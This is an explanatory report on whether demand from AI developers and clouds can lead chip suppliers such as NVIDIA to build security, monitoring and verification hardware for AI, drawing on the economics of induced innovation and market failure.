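# Can customer demand lead suppliers to build safety hardware for AI?

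## The hardware, its buyers and its makers

Safety-enabling hardware means chips, devices and enclosures that secure AI systems, monitor them, or let other people verify claims about them. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the cloud companies that rent them computing power, would run most of this hardware, but they design little of it. Most of their AI chips come from other firms, especially NVIDIA, as do most of the servers, memory and network parts around them. The question is whether demand from these buyers could lead the suppliers to build safety-enabling hardware, much as demand for speed leads them to build faster chips.

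The answer determines who has to act to get the hardware built. If customer demand is enough, a large developer can require the feature in its next order and wait. If it isn't, a government or foundation has to pay for the feature, or a law has to require it, and time spent persuading developers to ask for it is mostly wasted. The lead times are long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters that count a chip's computations, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to carry them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

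Much of the policy literature uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines these as functions that serve AI policy goals and are located in the hardware used to develop or run AI. This hardware includes network cards and switches as well as AI chips. Some of these mechanisms need no new hardware, because an update to the firmware (the lowest layer of software on a device) can repurpose an existing feature. Suppliers are presumably easier to persuade to change firmware than to redesign a chip.

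### Three kinds of hardware

Secure hardware keeps people out of an AI system, sometimes even the machine's owners. It starts from a root of trust, a small part of the chip that must be correct for all the other security checks to work. In NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, the root of trust consists of keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. When the chip starts, it uses these keys to check the signature on its firmware.

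Confidential computing builds on that foundation by processing data inside a hardware-protected area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read it. If a developer runs its model on a rented chip, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would want) are meant to stay inside this area, out of reach of the cloud's administrators and operating system. But a series of published attacks defeated the protections of Intel's SGX, an early technology of this kind for ordinary processors.

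A tamper-evident enclosure adds physical protection by showing that someone has opened it. Some proposed enclosures would also react to an intrusion. One design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would erase the device's secrets.

Monitoring hardware reports what chips are doing. A usage meter counts operations, and the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power draw. But its designers meant these counters for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest basis for metering usage by an owner who wants to cheat.

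Fleet telemetry is a continuous stream of readings from all the chips in a data centre. A small program on each server sends temperatures, power use and error reports to a dashboard. When a chip overheats, the operator gets an alert and can deal with it before it fails. NVIDIA offers such a service, Fleet Intelligence, for free. An overseer could use similar readings to detect AI training. Ansari reports that classifiers working from signals such as power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against a customer who disguises the job.

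Verification hardware gives an outsider evidence that does not rest on the operator's word. Its basic tool is attestation, a signed statement from a device that proves its identity and what software it is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) sets out the standard vocabulary: an attester produces the evidence, a verifier checks it and a relying party acts on the result. NVIDIA describes how this works for its own chips:

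1. Software on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs them with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA's root of trust.
3. The server sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA's remote attestation service.
4. The service compares them with reference values from the original firmware build and returns a pass or a fail.

Here the manufacturer is also the verifier. A data-centre operator has little reason to object to this when checking that its chips are genuine and up to date, but a foreign government checking compliance with a treaty might object strongly.

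Location verification times a chip's reply to a server to work out how far away the chip could be. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is within 750 kilometres of it, so it cannot be in mainland China.

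Workload verification is harder because it means proving what a chip has computed, such as how much training it has done, without revealing the model or the data. In one approach, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training. An inspector later reruns the training between two snapshots and checks whether the results match.

### What is on sale and what is on paper

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: "currently deployable", "near-term" (needs engineering work but no new research), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype) and "speculative". *Beyond Training* (2026) rates tools for overseeing AI models once they are in use. The approximate summary that follows draws on these two surveys and on suppliers' and press accounts.

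| Hardware | State in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and signature-checked start-up | On sale in data-centre AI chips | Ansari |
| Confidential computing | On sale, with gaps in the AI services that users reach | *Beyond Training* |
| Fleet telemetry | In use, free to owners of NVIDIA's data-centre chips | NVIDIA |
| Device attestation | In use, but not yet strong enough to resist a state with physical access | NVIDIA; Ansari |
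| Location check by signal delay | Demonstrated on H100 chips; tamper-resistant versions need research | Transformer; Ansari |
| Recognising AI training from power and network data | Deployable where the operator cooperates | Ansari |
| Tamper-resistant usage meter | Paper designs | Ansari |
| Enclosure that erases an AI chip's secrets | Paper designs | Ansari |
| Proof of a training run | Research protocols | Ansari |

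Safety components can be on sale without being built into a supplier's AI products. Google Cloud sells confidential virtual machines and an attestation service, but according to *Beyond Training*, its interface for running Gemini models does not offer protected execution. Location checks have advanced since Ansari's April ratings. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*, published at the end of November 2026, describes NVIDIA's monitoring software as a tool that verifies which chips a data centre has and where they are.

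The products on sale mostly protect or inform the firm that buys the chip, while the designs that exist only on paper would mostly inform others, such as a regulator or a rival government. Suppliers may be following customers' money, but technical difficulty alone could also explain the difference, because guarding a chip against its own owner is harder than guarding it on the owner's behalf. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, notes that commercial mechanisms typically do not aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

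### Who pays whom

An AI chip begins as a set of designs, some of which the chip's designer may take from outside. Arm, for instance, licenses processor designs, and OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust. A chip designer such as NVIDIA combines such blocks with its own work and pays a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture the result on machines from ASML and other toolmakers. Memory comes from further suppliers. Server makers build the chips into racks, clouds install the racks, developers rent time on them, and the developers' customers pay for the finished AI service. Money travels the opposite way:

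**AI customer → AI developer → cloud → server maker → chip designer → foundry, memory maker and design licensor**

Real purchases do not always pass through every step of the supply chain. NVIDIA distinguishes direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy its products through direct customers. Server makers, distributors and system integrators count as direct customers, while cloud companies and AI developers appear in both groups. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of NVIDIA's $81.6 billion in revenue. These shares may overstate the customers' own buying power, because a direct customer may be a server maker filling other firms' orders. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts for the year to January 2026, attributes an estimated 76% of data-centre revenue from Taiwan-based customers to end customers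 in the United States and Europe.

Large buyers can therefore purchase through an intermediary. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that in one quarter of 2025, two indirect customers each accounted for more than 10% of NVIDIA's revenue. They bought mainly through two direct customers identified only as A and B. An unnamed "AI research and development company" bought by both routes.

Many developers usually get their AI hardware through the cloud. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes AI model makers as using its hardware and software hosted at cloud providers. Suppose one of them wants a tamper-resistant usage meter in the chips it rents. The developer pays the cloud, the cloud pays a server maker and the server maker pays NVIDIA, so the developer is three purchases away from the firm that would have to change its design. It is two purchases away if the cloud buys directly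 from NVIDIA, and one if the developer buys its own chips directly. A change to a licensed design or to the memory adds another purchase. Clouds that design their own chips can also shorten the chain. A developer that doesn't buy from NVIDIA directly may well still talk to its engineers, but it has no order of its own that it could make conditional on the meter.

NVIDIA invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds during the April quarter, and it says that some of these investments are in AI model makers that may indirectly buy or use its products. When a developer is partly funded by its supplier, it is less clear that it can put independent pressure on that supplier.

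A further difficulty with verification hardware is that the party relying on the evidence, such as a regulator, may have no part in buying or selling the hardware. A developer might still buy it to convince the regulator, but its demand would then depend on how much it gains from being believed.

### Four causes and a test

Customers' purchases are only one possible reason for a safety feature to appear in a chip. A purchase counts here only if a firm chooses a product, or pays more for it, because of the feature, and a firm can welcome a feature without doing either. CNAS reported in 2024 that leading AI developers had expressed a need for higher standards in physical security and confidential computing, but this does not show how much they would have paid for them.

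Governments also buy hardware, and military orders can resemble commercial ones. CNAS notes that defence products already make wide use of hardware-enabled mechanisms. But a feature built for military orders is weak evidence of what commercial orders could achieve, because a defence ministry has adversaries and a budget that an ordinary cloud company does not.

A legal mandate works by making permission to sell depend on a feature. The Chip Security Act, an American bill that had not become law by December 2026 according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect a diversion. CNAS had proposed a softer rule that would exempt chips with specified security features from new export restrictions. Rules of this type can look like customer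 demand because they lead customers to ask for the feature. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at a server reseller with business in Malaysia who would gladly adopt NVIDIA's monitoring software if that helped to get chips approved for export there. He wants the software for the sake of the approval, and would have no reason to ask for it without the licensing rule.

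Grants pay for research whether or not anybody later buys the product. CNAS recommended direct federal funding through bodies such as DARPA, the defence research agency, and philanthropic foundations can also fund this work. A grant may fund a design up to a working prototype that still has no customers.

The following sections apply one test to each case to tell these causes apart: would the supplier have built the feature without the demand? Suppliers can have their own reasons to build one. For example, O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip designers might want to monitor usage to enforce their terms of service, since some customers have broken NVIDIA's rules by wiring cheaper gaming chips together for AI training. For fleet telemetry, the test gives a fairly clear answer. NVIDIA developed its service with feedback from two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, but it also drew on technology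 and experience from running hundreds of thousands of its own chips. It probably would have built something similar without either company, though perhaps later or in a less useful form.

Nobody can observe what a supplier would have done without the demand, so the test has to rely on indirect evidence. A contract that makes payment conditional on a feature is strong evidence, particularly if it predates the design, while a customer's praise after launch is very weak evidence. It also helps if a supplier sells to several markets and adds the feature only in the one where buyers asked for it, provided that the law is the same in each. Suppliers may also respond to a law before it passes. In the week that its chief executive was due before Congress, with the Chip Security Act pending, NVIDIA announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking software. No customer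 had ordered the tracking and no statute yet required it, but if the company acted to placate lawmakers, the cause still counts as a mandate.

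## Theory of how demand directs invention

Demand pull is economists' name for the view that expected sales determine how much people invent and what they invent. The rival view, technology push, is that inventors make what new knowledge allows, regardless of what buyers ask for. Most economists now think both matter, so the useful question about AI chips is how strongly demand can influence invention, and under what conditions.

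### Dear inputs and large markets

In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of his 1932 book *The Theory of Wages*, the British economist John Hicks asked why most inventions seemed to save labour rather than capital. He thought this might partly be an illusion, because labour-saving inventions cause more social friction and so attract more notice. The physical sciences might also have happened to favour heavy machinery, although wireless came out of physics too and saved capital. His own explanation was that capital had grown faster than labour for centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive. He argued that a change in relative prices is itself "a spur to invention" and directs inventors towards using less of whatever has become more expensive.

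Hicks called these inventions "induced" and all others "autonomous". He saw no reason for autonomous inventions to favour one side over the other in the long run. He also noticed that some induced inventions would have been profitable even at the old prices if anyone had known of them. In those cases, the price change leads to the invention by making people search.

An AI developer can protect its models with guards, vetted staff and locked buildings, and it can hire auditors to vouch for what it does. On Hicks's account, if these become more expensive, somebody will look for a chip that does part of the job. But this applies only to costs that the buyer pays. A developer loses money when a thief copies its model, so it will pay something to prevent that. It does not pay for the harm that the stolen model might do to strangers, so on this account that harm does not prompt invention.

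Jacob Schmookler, an American economist who worked with patent counts, centred his theory on how many customers an invention needs, a question Hicks had said little about. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, Schmookler (1962) argued that expected benefits and the state of knowledge both drive invention, and he developed the argument most fully in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, summarises the theory as resting on two premises. The first is that the ability to invent is widespread, flexible and responsive to profit. The second is that a larger market attracts more invention, partly because an invention earns more there and partly because inventive people run into a problem more often when more people are working on it.

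Chance encounters with a problem may matter a good deal for inventions related to AI chips. Technicians in every large data centre deal with overheating chips, and some of them will think of a better sensor or dashboard. Hardly anyone has yet had to convince a foreign inspector that a training run was as small as declared, so few people have had reason to think of a better way to do it.

Schmookler accepted that firms in fields such as chemicals and electronics had an advantage at inventing because they could draw on a rich and growing body of science. But he thought this knowledge was so adaptable that firms chose where to apply it by relative profit. Industries with a lot of knowledge would then invent for the industries that spent a lot. Chip design seems a fair example of adaptable knowledge, since a firm that can design a fast processor can probably also design an encryption engine.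 Scherer retested the theory on patents from 443 American corporations and found a weaker link between demand and invention than Schmookler had. For production equipment, the link was still substantial, and it was at least as strong when one industry sold the invention to another as when firms invented for their own use.

### Acemoglu's two effects

In the 1960s economists turned Hicks's idea into formal models. These relied on the awkward assumption that firms chose the technology that would cut their current costs fastest, rather than the one that would earn them the most profit. In *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001), the MIT economist Acemoglu explains why the modellers needed this assumption. If a firm can improve its technology as well as hire more labour and capital, then doubling all three more than doubles its output, and a competitive firm has no best size. Acemoglu in effect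 added suppliers to the model by building on later growth theory, in which separate firms invent the machines and sell them to users at a markup.

His economy makes two goods. One requires labour and machines that work only with labour. The other requires a second input, which he calls Z and which could be skilled workers or capital, and machines that work only with Z. Each machine has a single maker, which charges a fixed markup over its cost. Users buy more machines if their product sells for more, and also if they employ more of the input that the machines work with. The value of inventing a machine is the stream of profits from selling it, discounted at the interest rate. Dividing the value for one type of machine by the value for the other gives the relative incentive to invent:

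**value of a Z-machine ÷ value of a labour-machine = (price of the Z-good ÷ price of the labour-good)^(1/β) × (quantity of Z ÷ quantity of labour)**

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the input itself, as opposed to the machines, contributes to production. The bracket with the prices is the price effect, which means that inventors prefer to serve users whose product is expensive. The bracket with the quantities is the market-size effect, which favours the more plentiful input because more users can buy the machine.

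These effects can work against each other. Suppose β is 0.5, so that the price ratio is squared, and the quantity of Z doubles relative to labour. The relative price of the Z-good falls because more of it reaches the market. If the price falls by 20%, the incentive to invent for Z rises by 28% (2 × 0.8² = 1.28). If it falls by 30%, the incentive shrinks by 2% (2 × 0.7² = 0.98). As Acemoglu (2002) explains in *Directed Technical Change*, the outcome depends on how easily the economy can substitute one input for the other. When substitution is easy, the price falls only a little, so the incentive to invent for Z rises.

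The Z-good here could be computing that has to stay secret, and the other good ordinary computing. A chip designer has more reason to work on confidentiality if customers do more secret work, or if each hour of it earns more. But the direction of invention depends on how this incentive compares with the incentive to improve ordinary computing. The AI boom has enlarged the market for faster chips as well as safer ones, so growth alone does not direct invention towards safety. The analogy is not exact, because Acemoglu's machines are useless outside their own sector, whereas a chip designer can sell much the same chip to everybody and has to decide whether every chip should include the confidentiality feature.

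### Users who build the first version

In all these theories, the supplier somehow knows what buyers will want. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, doubted that ordinary customers could tell suppliers this, because people have trouble imagining uses outside their own experience. In *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (1988), he recommends instead asking "lead users", who face a need months or years before most of the market does and stand to gain a lot from a solution. They often build what they need because they can't buy it yet.

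He and his colleagues tested this on software for designing printed circuit boards, the boards that hold and connect a device's chips. Designers were packing components ever more densely, and commercial software wasn't keeping up. Of 136 questionnaire respondents, 23% reported that their firms had built their own design systems. The researchers then used a statistical method to sort the respondents into 38 lead users and 98 others. Among the lead users, 87% had built their own system, compared with 1% of the others. This contrast partly reflects how the groups were formed, because having built a system was one of the answers used to sort respondents, and it was the best single indicator of who belonged to the lead group.

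The next step produced better evidence. Experts from five lead-user firms, including Bell Laboratories and Raytheon, specified the best system they could, using only features that at least one of them already had working. The researchers described this system to a wider sample of users, alongside the best commercial product and a special-purpose system that one lead user had made for laying out curved boards. Of the 71 who gave usable answers, 79% put the experts' system first and 5% the commercial product. They still preferred the experts' system at twice the price. Nobody had to spend any money, but the answers suggest that a few advanced users had seen what the others would want.

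Some AI developers look like lead users of secure hardware. They own models worth stealing, and they may face capable thieves earlier than a bank or a hospital does. But they fit the definition only if other buyers will later have the same need. The curved-board system was useful to the firm that made it, but only 6.5% of respondents put it first. A tamper-resistant usage meter could likewise be valuable to a developer that has to satisfy a regulator but of no practical use to most chip buyers.

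Lead users of circuit-board software could write it themselves, but few AI developers can make their own advanced chips. Developers can build the parts around the chip, such as software and perhaps enclosures, and show a supplier what works. Von Hippel expected users to build prototypes only where they would gain enough to justify the effort. Where the gain is smaller, a supplier can still learn from lead users what is needed, but it has to build the product itself.

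### Mowery and Rosenberg's objection

By the late 1970s, several studies of individual firms had concluded that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation, and people in policy debates quoted them widely. This mattered because if demand leads to inventions, a government has less reason to pay for basic research. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reexamined these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and argued that most of them had not shown demand to be dominant.

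Their main complaint was that the studies defined "demand" too broadly. In economics, effective demand is a want that somebody is willing and able to pay for, so it comes with a price and a quantity. In the studies, a perceived need could count as demand. But people always need far more than they get. A need that has existed for decades cannot explain why an invention appeared in one year rather than another, or why inventors met that need and left many others unmet. AI developers' expressed need for better physical security is weak evidence for the same reason.

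The studies also had a sampling problem. Researchers who start from successful innovations will nearly always find a customer, because a product without customers would not have succeeded. To learn whether demand causes invention, they would also have to study things that customers wanted but nobody made. For AI chips, that means studying designs that exist only on paper as well as features on sale.

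Mowery and Rosenberg also objected that many of the studies did not examine invention itself. SAPPHO, a British project that compared commercially successful innovations with failures, could show what helps a new product sell. Its finding that understanding customers helps sales is hardly surprising, and it does not explain where the invention came from. Several studies treated the spread of an existing invention as invention. In others, the results did not support the conclusions.

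Finally, the studies had mostly left out basic research and the question of what was technically possible. Buyers can want a product badly, and have the money for it, while nobody knows how to make it. If a laboratory then finds a way and the product sells, a survey of the firm will record that it met a demand, even though the demand already existed and it was the science that changed. A chip that can protect its secrets from a state with unlimited physical access may be a product that buyers want today but nobody knows how to make.

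### What survives the objection

Mowery and Rosenberg argued against the claim that demand governs innovation. They accepted that demand is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Demand can still play an important role in which products a firm develops, and how soon, if engineers already know how to make them or could learn to at a tolerable cost.

Scherer's figures fit this reading. Differences in sales between industries explained 24% of the variation in their patent counts. When he also sorted the industries into seven groups by how rich their technical knowledge seemed, the figure rose to 81%. When he used logarithms, it rose from 35% to 65%. He sorted the industries by judgement, but did so before running the analysis. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, later re-examined eight studies from the debate and found them inconclusive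 about whether push or pull matters more.

The strict definition of demand, which counts only demand with a known price and quantity, also implies that demand can never cause anything very new. Teubal and Twiss (1979), in *On User Needs and Need Determination*, pointed out that a really new product comes before its market, so no demand curve for it can exist while the inventor is at work. Defining demand by the supplier's expectations avoids this problem. A supplier invests because it believes that enough customers will pay enough, and that belief can rest on anything from a hunch to a signed order. Nelson (1959) had already connected demand and science in this way. In his account, perceived profit motivates invention, and scientific knowledge matters because it changes what an invention costs.

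Buyers differ in how much they can do to make those expectations accurate. Guerzoni (2010), in *The impact of market size and users’ sophistication on innovation*, treats users' sophistication, meaning how precisely they know their own needs, as a dimension of demand separate from market size. In his model, sophisticated users tell the supplier what they want, which makes a new product more likely to succeed. They also want different things from one another, which splits the market into smaller pieces. The expected profit from a better product made for one piece is

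**chance of success × extra value of the better product × (number of customers ÷ number of pieces)**

Suppose that greater sophistication among buyers raises an invention's chance of success from 50% to 80% but splits the market into four equal pieces instead of two. The expected profit from serving one piece then falls by a fifth. Buyers of safety hardware would therefore have a reason to agree on one specification. If five developers each ask for a different tamper-evident enclosure, each market may be too small to justify a supplier's investment, even if the developers know exactly what they need.

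Guerzoni's model also implies a minimum market size, below which innovation is unprofitable. In small markets of unsophisticated users, demand leads to no innovation. Large markets of unsophisticated users get cheaper versions of a standard product, and small markets of sophisticated users get specialised products. Large markets of sophisticated users split between firms that sell the standard product and firms that serve niches. AI chips look most like this last type, since a few very large and expert buyers share the market with many others. Guerzoni derived these results from assumptions and did not test them against data.

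### The supplier's calculation

A supplier considering a safety feature can put these ideas into one sum:

**profit = (expected premium × units sold at that premium) − (unit cost × units built) − design cost**

The premium is the extra price a buyer will pay for the feature. Market size determines the number of units, and the state of technical knowledge determines the design cost, which has no upper limit if nobody knows how to build the feature. Monopoly, hold-up (when a buyer forces down the price after the supplier has invested) and free-riding among buyers can all change the answer, but the simple version is still informative.

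A hypothetical supplier sells 5 million chips. A security feature would cost $100 million to design and $20 per chip to include. Buyers of a tenth of the chips would pay $300 more per chip for the feature, and the other buyers would pay nothing extra. In this example, the supplier can charge the premium to only the buyers who want the feature, for instance by leaving it switched off for everyone else.

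| Option | Premiums | Unit costs | Design cost | Result | Share of buyers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built into every chip | $150 million | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million loss | 13.3% |
| Separate version | $150 million | $10 million | $100 million | $40 million gain, before the cost of a second version | 7.1%, before that cost |
| Software on existing circuits, same design cost | $150 million | about zero | $100 million | $50 million gain | 6.7% |
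| Software on existing circuits, $20 million design cost | $150 million | about zero | $20 million | $130 million gain | 1.3% |

Selling half a million chips at $300 each to buyers who want the feature brings in $150 million, whether the supplier builds it into every chip or makes a separate version. Building it into every chip loses money because the supplier also pays to add it to 4.5 million chips whose buyers don't care about it. A separate version avoids that expense but needs its own manufacturing set-up, testing and stock. If these cost more than $40 million, the separate version loses money too, and demand from a tenth of the market isn't enough to get the feature built.

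A larger market helps only if enough buyers will pay for the built-in feature. If the supplier sold 10 million chips and a tenth of buyers were still willing to pay the $300 premium, the feature would just break even, because the design cost would be spread over twice as many chips. But the feature also adds $20 to the cost of making each chip. If fewer than one buyer in fifteen will pay the premium, the average premium per chip is less than $20, so each additional chip adds to the loss, however large the market.

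The supplier may also doubt that the feature will satisfy the buyers who asked for it. Suppose it can make the separate version for no extra cost. It spends the $100 million on design whether or not the feature works for those buyers, but earns $140 million after unit costs only if it does. It should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of success is above about 71%. An expert buyer that specifies the feature exactly can raise this estimate, and so can a binding order.

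The supplier may also want the feature for its own use, such as catching customers who break its terms of service. If that use were worth $60 million to the supplier, the built-in version would come out $10 million ahead. Customers would cover three-quarters of the cost, but neither their demand nor the supplier's own use would be enough alone to get the feature built.

Software changes this calculation the most. If the chip already has the necessary circuits for some other purpose, enabling the safety feature in software adds almost no cost per chip. The supplier can sell a licence to the tenth of buyers who want it without making a second version of the chip. It may also be able to sell the update to past buyers. With a design cost of $20 million, it would break even by charging a premium of only $40 on each of the same half a million chips.

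Software cannot make the circuits it relies on more resistant to tampering. A usage meter built on the H100's exposed activity counters, for example, would suit a cooperative owner better than a suspicious inspector. Buyers who would pay $300 for tamper resistance might pay very little for such a meter. Demand for the software also does not explain why anyone put the circuits there.

A supplier may not build a safety feature even if it would be profitable. In Schmookler's theory, inventors go where the profit is highest, so the feature has to be more profitable than anything else the same engineers could work on. NVIDIA's revenue in the April 2026 quarter was about $37 million an hour. A supplier of that size might reasonably turn down a $40 million feature if it risked delaying the next chip by a day.

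## Theory of why suppliers may not build what buyers want

Buyers can value a safety feature at more than it costs and still not get it. Economists have described several conditions that cause this, and seven of them could apply to AI chips. These conditions have different remedies, so a developer that mistakes one condition for another may spend a lot of money on the wrong remedy.

### Quality set for the marginal buyer

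A monopolist that charges everyone the same price can raise it only as far as its least eager customer, called the marginal buyer, will accept. Spence (1975) argued in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* that such monopolists choose the wrong level of quality because prices don't reflect how much the other customers value it.

Suppose a supplier sells ten servers at $50,000 each, the most each customer will pay, and makes $40,000 on each. A security feature would cost $20,000 to design and nothing to add to each server. Nine customers value it at $4,000 each and the tenth at $500, for a total of $36,500, so the feature is worth building. But the supplier can raise the price by only $500 without losing the tenth customer, which brings in $5,000. If it raises the price by $4,000 instead, it gains $36,000 from the nine and loses $40,000 on the tenth, so it leaves the feature out. In a market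 like this, the customers who care most about quality complain but keep buying.

Selling two versions at different prices is the obvious remedy, but it gives the supplier a reason to make the cheaper one worse. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, quotes the French economist Jules Dupuit on why some railways carried third-class passengers in open carriages with wooden benches. A roof would have cost little, but the companies wanted to stop people who could afford second class from travelling third.

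Versions don't fully solve the problem even for software, where a supplier can copy and degrade its best product for free. In the model that Dall’Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, use to study this case, costs depend only on the quality of the best version. The efficient choice is to give everybody that version, and to improve it until

**cost of a little more quality = its value to the average buyer**

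A monopolist stops sooner, when

**cost of a little more quality = share of buyers who get the best version × its value to the least keen of them**

The formulas behind the paper's illustrations imply that the monopolist's best version has about 65% of the efficient quality and that about 19% of buyers get a degraded version. Banning degraded versions would give more buyers the best one, but the supplier would then invest even less in it. The model fits features that a supplier enables in software better than it fits circuits, which cost money to copy.

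Spence suggested that regulating a monopolist's rate of return might have advantages where quality can vary. A regulator setting quality directly would need to know what a feature is worth to the average customer, information that prices do not contain.

A supplier that can already sell every unit has even less to gain from a new feature. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, reports that Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told investors in August that supply would allow 70% growth in the next financial year and that demand was much greater. A sold-out supplier can still charge more for a chip with the feature, but it can't sell more chips and might sell fewer. NVIDIA's revenue in the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A feature that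 took up enough chip area or testing time to cut output by 1% would cost a supplier of that size more than $1 billion in revenue a quarter.

Price rises without any improvement in the product are a sign that demand exceeds supply. Gerut cites an investor's note that NVIDIA had been raising prices by about 15% to pass on the cost of memory. Customers who accept such increases are unlikely to refuse a chip because it lacks a usage meter. They could offer to pay for the output the supplier would lose by adding one, but this might cost far more than the meter itself. Otherwise they have to wait until supply catches up and the supplier needs their orders again.

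### Hold-up

A supplier risks hold-up when it has to spend money on a product that only one buyer can use. Oliver Williamson wrote about this in the 1970s, as did Klein, Crawford and Alchian in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978).

Suppose a small firm could design a tamper-evident enclosure to fit one developer's racks. The design would cost $30 million and the manufacturing $20 million, and the developer values the enclosures at $70 million, so the two could share a gain of $20 million. But the firm can't recover the $30 million once it is spent, and nobody else wants the enclosures, so any price above $20 million is then better for the firm than no sale. If the two sides bargain at this point and split the remaining $50 million gain equally, the developer pays $45 million and the firm loses $5 million overall, so a firm that expects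 this won't design the enclosure.

One sign of hold-up is a capable supplier that refuses to start until the buyer has paid for the design. Hold-up probably matters more for a small maker of enclosures than for a large chip designer, which can sell most of its features to many customers.

A security feature can also harm its buyers by making it hard for them to switch suppliers. If a developer builds its security procedures around one supplier's attestation service, the supplier may later raise the price. Anderson cites a result from network economics that the value of a firm's customer base equals the total cost of those customers switching to a competitor. On that view, a supplier has an incentive to sell security features that make switching difficult.

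The usual remedy is a contract that fixes the price, or covers the design cost, before the work begins. An advance market commitment does something similar for a whole market. Both have to describe a product that does not exist yet, and "tamper-resistant" is hard to define. The buyer can use a vague definition to reject a good product, but if the definition is a precise list of tests, the supplier can pass them with a poor product. If the buyer pays for the design in advance, it also bears the risk of failure, and the supplier has less reason to make the design succeed.

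### Large buyers

Inderst and Wey (2010), in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, found that a large buyer can strengthen a supplier's incentive to innovate. People often assume the opposite, because a large buyer can demand a lower price. But even if the buyer reduces the supplier's total profit, it can increase the extra profit the supplier would earn from a further improvement.

In this model, a supplier first decides how much to invest in cutting its costs. It then bargains separately with each buyer, and the buyers compete for customers. If a buyer and the supplier can't agree, the buyer can make the product itself by paying a fixed cost. Large buyers have a stronger bargaining position because they can spread that cost over more units.

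Suppose a supplier and a small buyer earn $100 million together and split it equally, because the buyer has no good alternative. If an improvement adds $20 million, the supplier gets $10 million of it. A large buyer could earn $70 million by making the product itself, so it insists on $70 million, leaving the supplier $30 million. But it can't demand more than that $70 million, so the supplier keeps all $20 million from the improvement. If the improvement costs $15 million, the supplier makes it for the large buyer and not for the small one, even though the large buyer is the less profitable customer.

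In the model, the improvement also makes leaving the supplier less attractive to the large buyer, because it helps the buyer's competitors, which use the same supplier. If the large buyer's alternative falls in value from $70 million to $65 million, the supplier gains another $5 million.

Inderst and Wey extend their results from lower costs to better quality, but the results may not apply as well to a safety feature. A usage meter that doesn't help the buyer's competitors win customers does not weaken the buyer's alternative, so the second effect disappears. The rest of the argument depends on a theory of bargaining in which an alternative matters only if it is worth more than the buyer would get without it. Under the other bargaining rule in the paper, the two sides always split the gain over the alternative, and the supplier gets half of the improvement from large and small buyers alike.

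The large cloud companies that design their own chips come closest to the powerful buyers in the model. According to Tom's Hardware, the largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the October quarter. But an alternative chip puts pressure on the supplier to add a safety feature only if the buyer cares about that feature when choosing between the two chips. Evidence of this pressure would be a supplier adding a feature after a large customer had got it working in its own chip.

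Buyers can strengthen their position by developing an alternative to their supplier, though they pay for it even if they never use it. They could also combine. In *Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives*, Inderst and Wey (2007) found that large buyers could lead suppliers short of capacity to produce more. However, buyers in their model merge only across separate markets, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers, so the model supports combining less strongly than it appears to. Higher output would also ease a chip shortage without making the chips safer.

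### Benefits that go to other people

Buyers pay for the benefits they expect to receive. The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, gave an example from the early days of internet attacks. A computer user might spend $100 on software that protects their own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using that machine to attack Amazon. AI developers may be similarly reluctant to pay for hardware that protects strangers from a stolen model. If so, they will spend freely on protecting themselves but won't order features that protect others, even if they praise those features.

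A law can move the cost of harm to the firm that can prevent it. Anderson compares American banks, which had to prove the customer wrong in disputes over cash machine transactions, with banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The European banks became careless and suffered much more fraud, although they spent more on security. But courts would have a harder time with harm from a stolen AI model. The thief may cause the harm years later, it may be impossible to show which copy was used, and the damages could exceed everything the developer owns.

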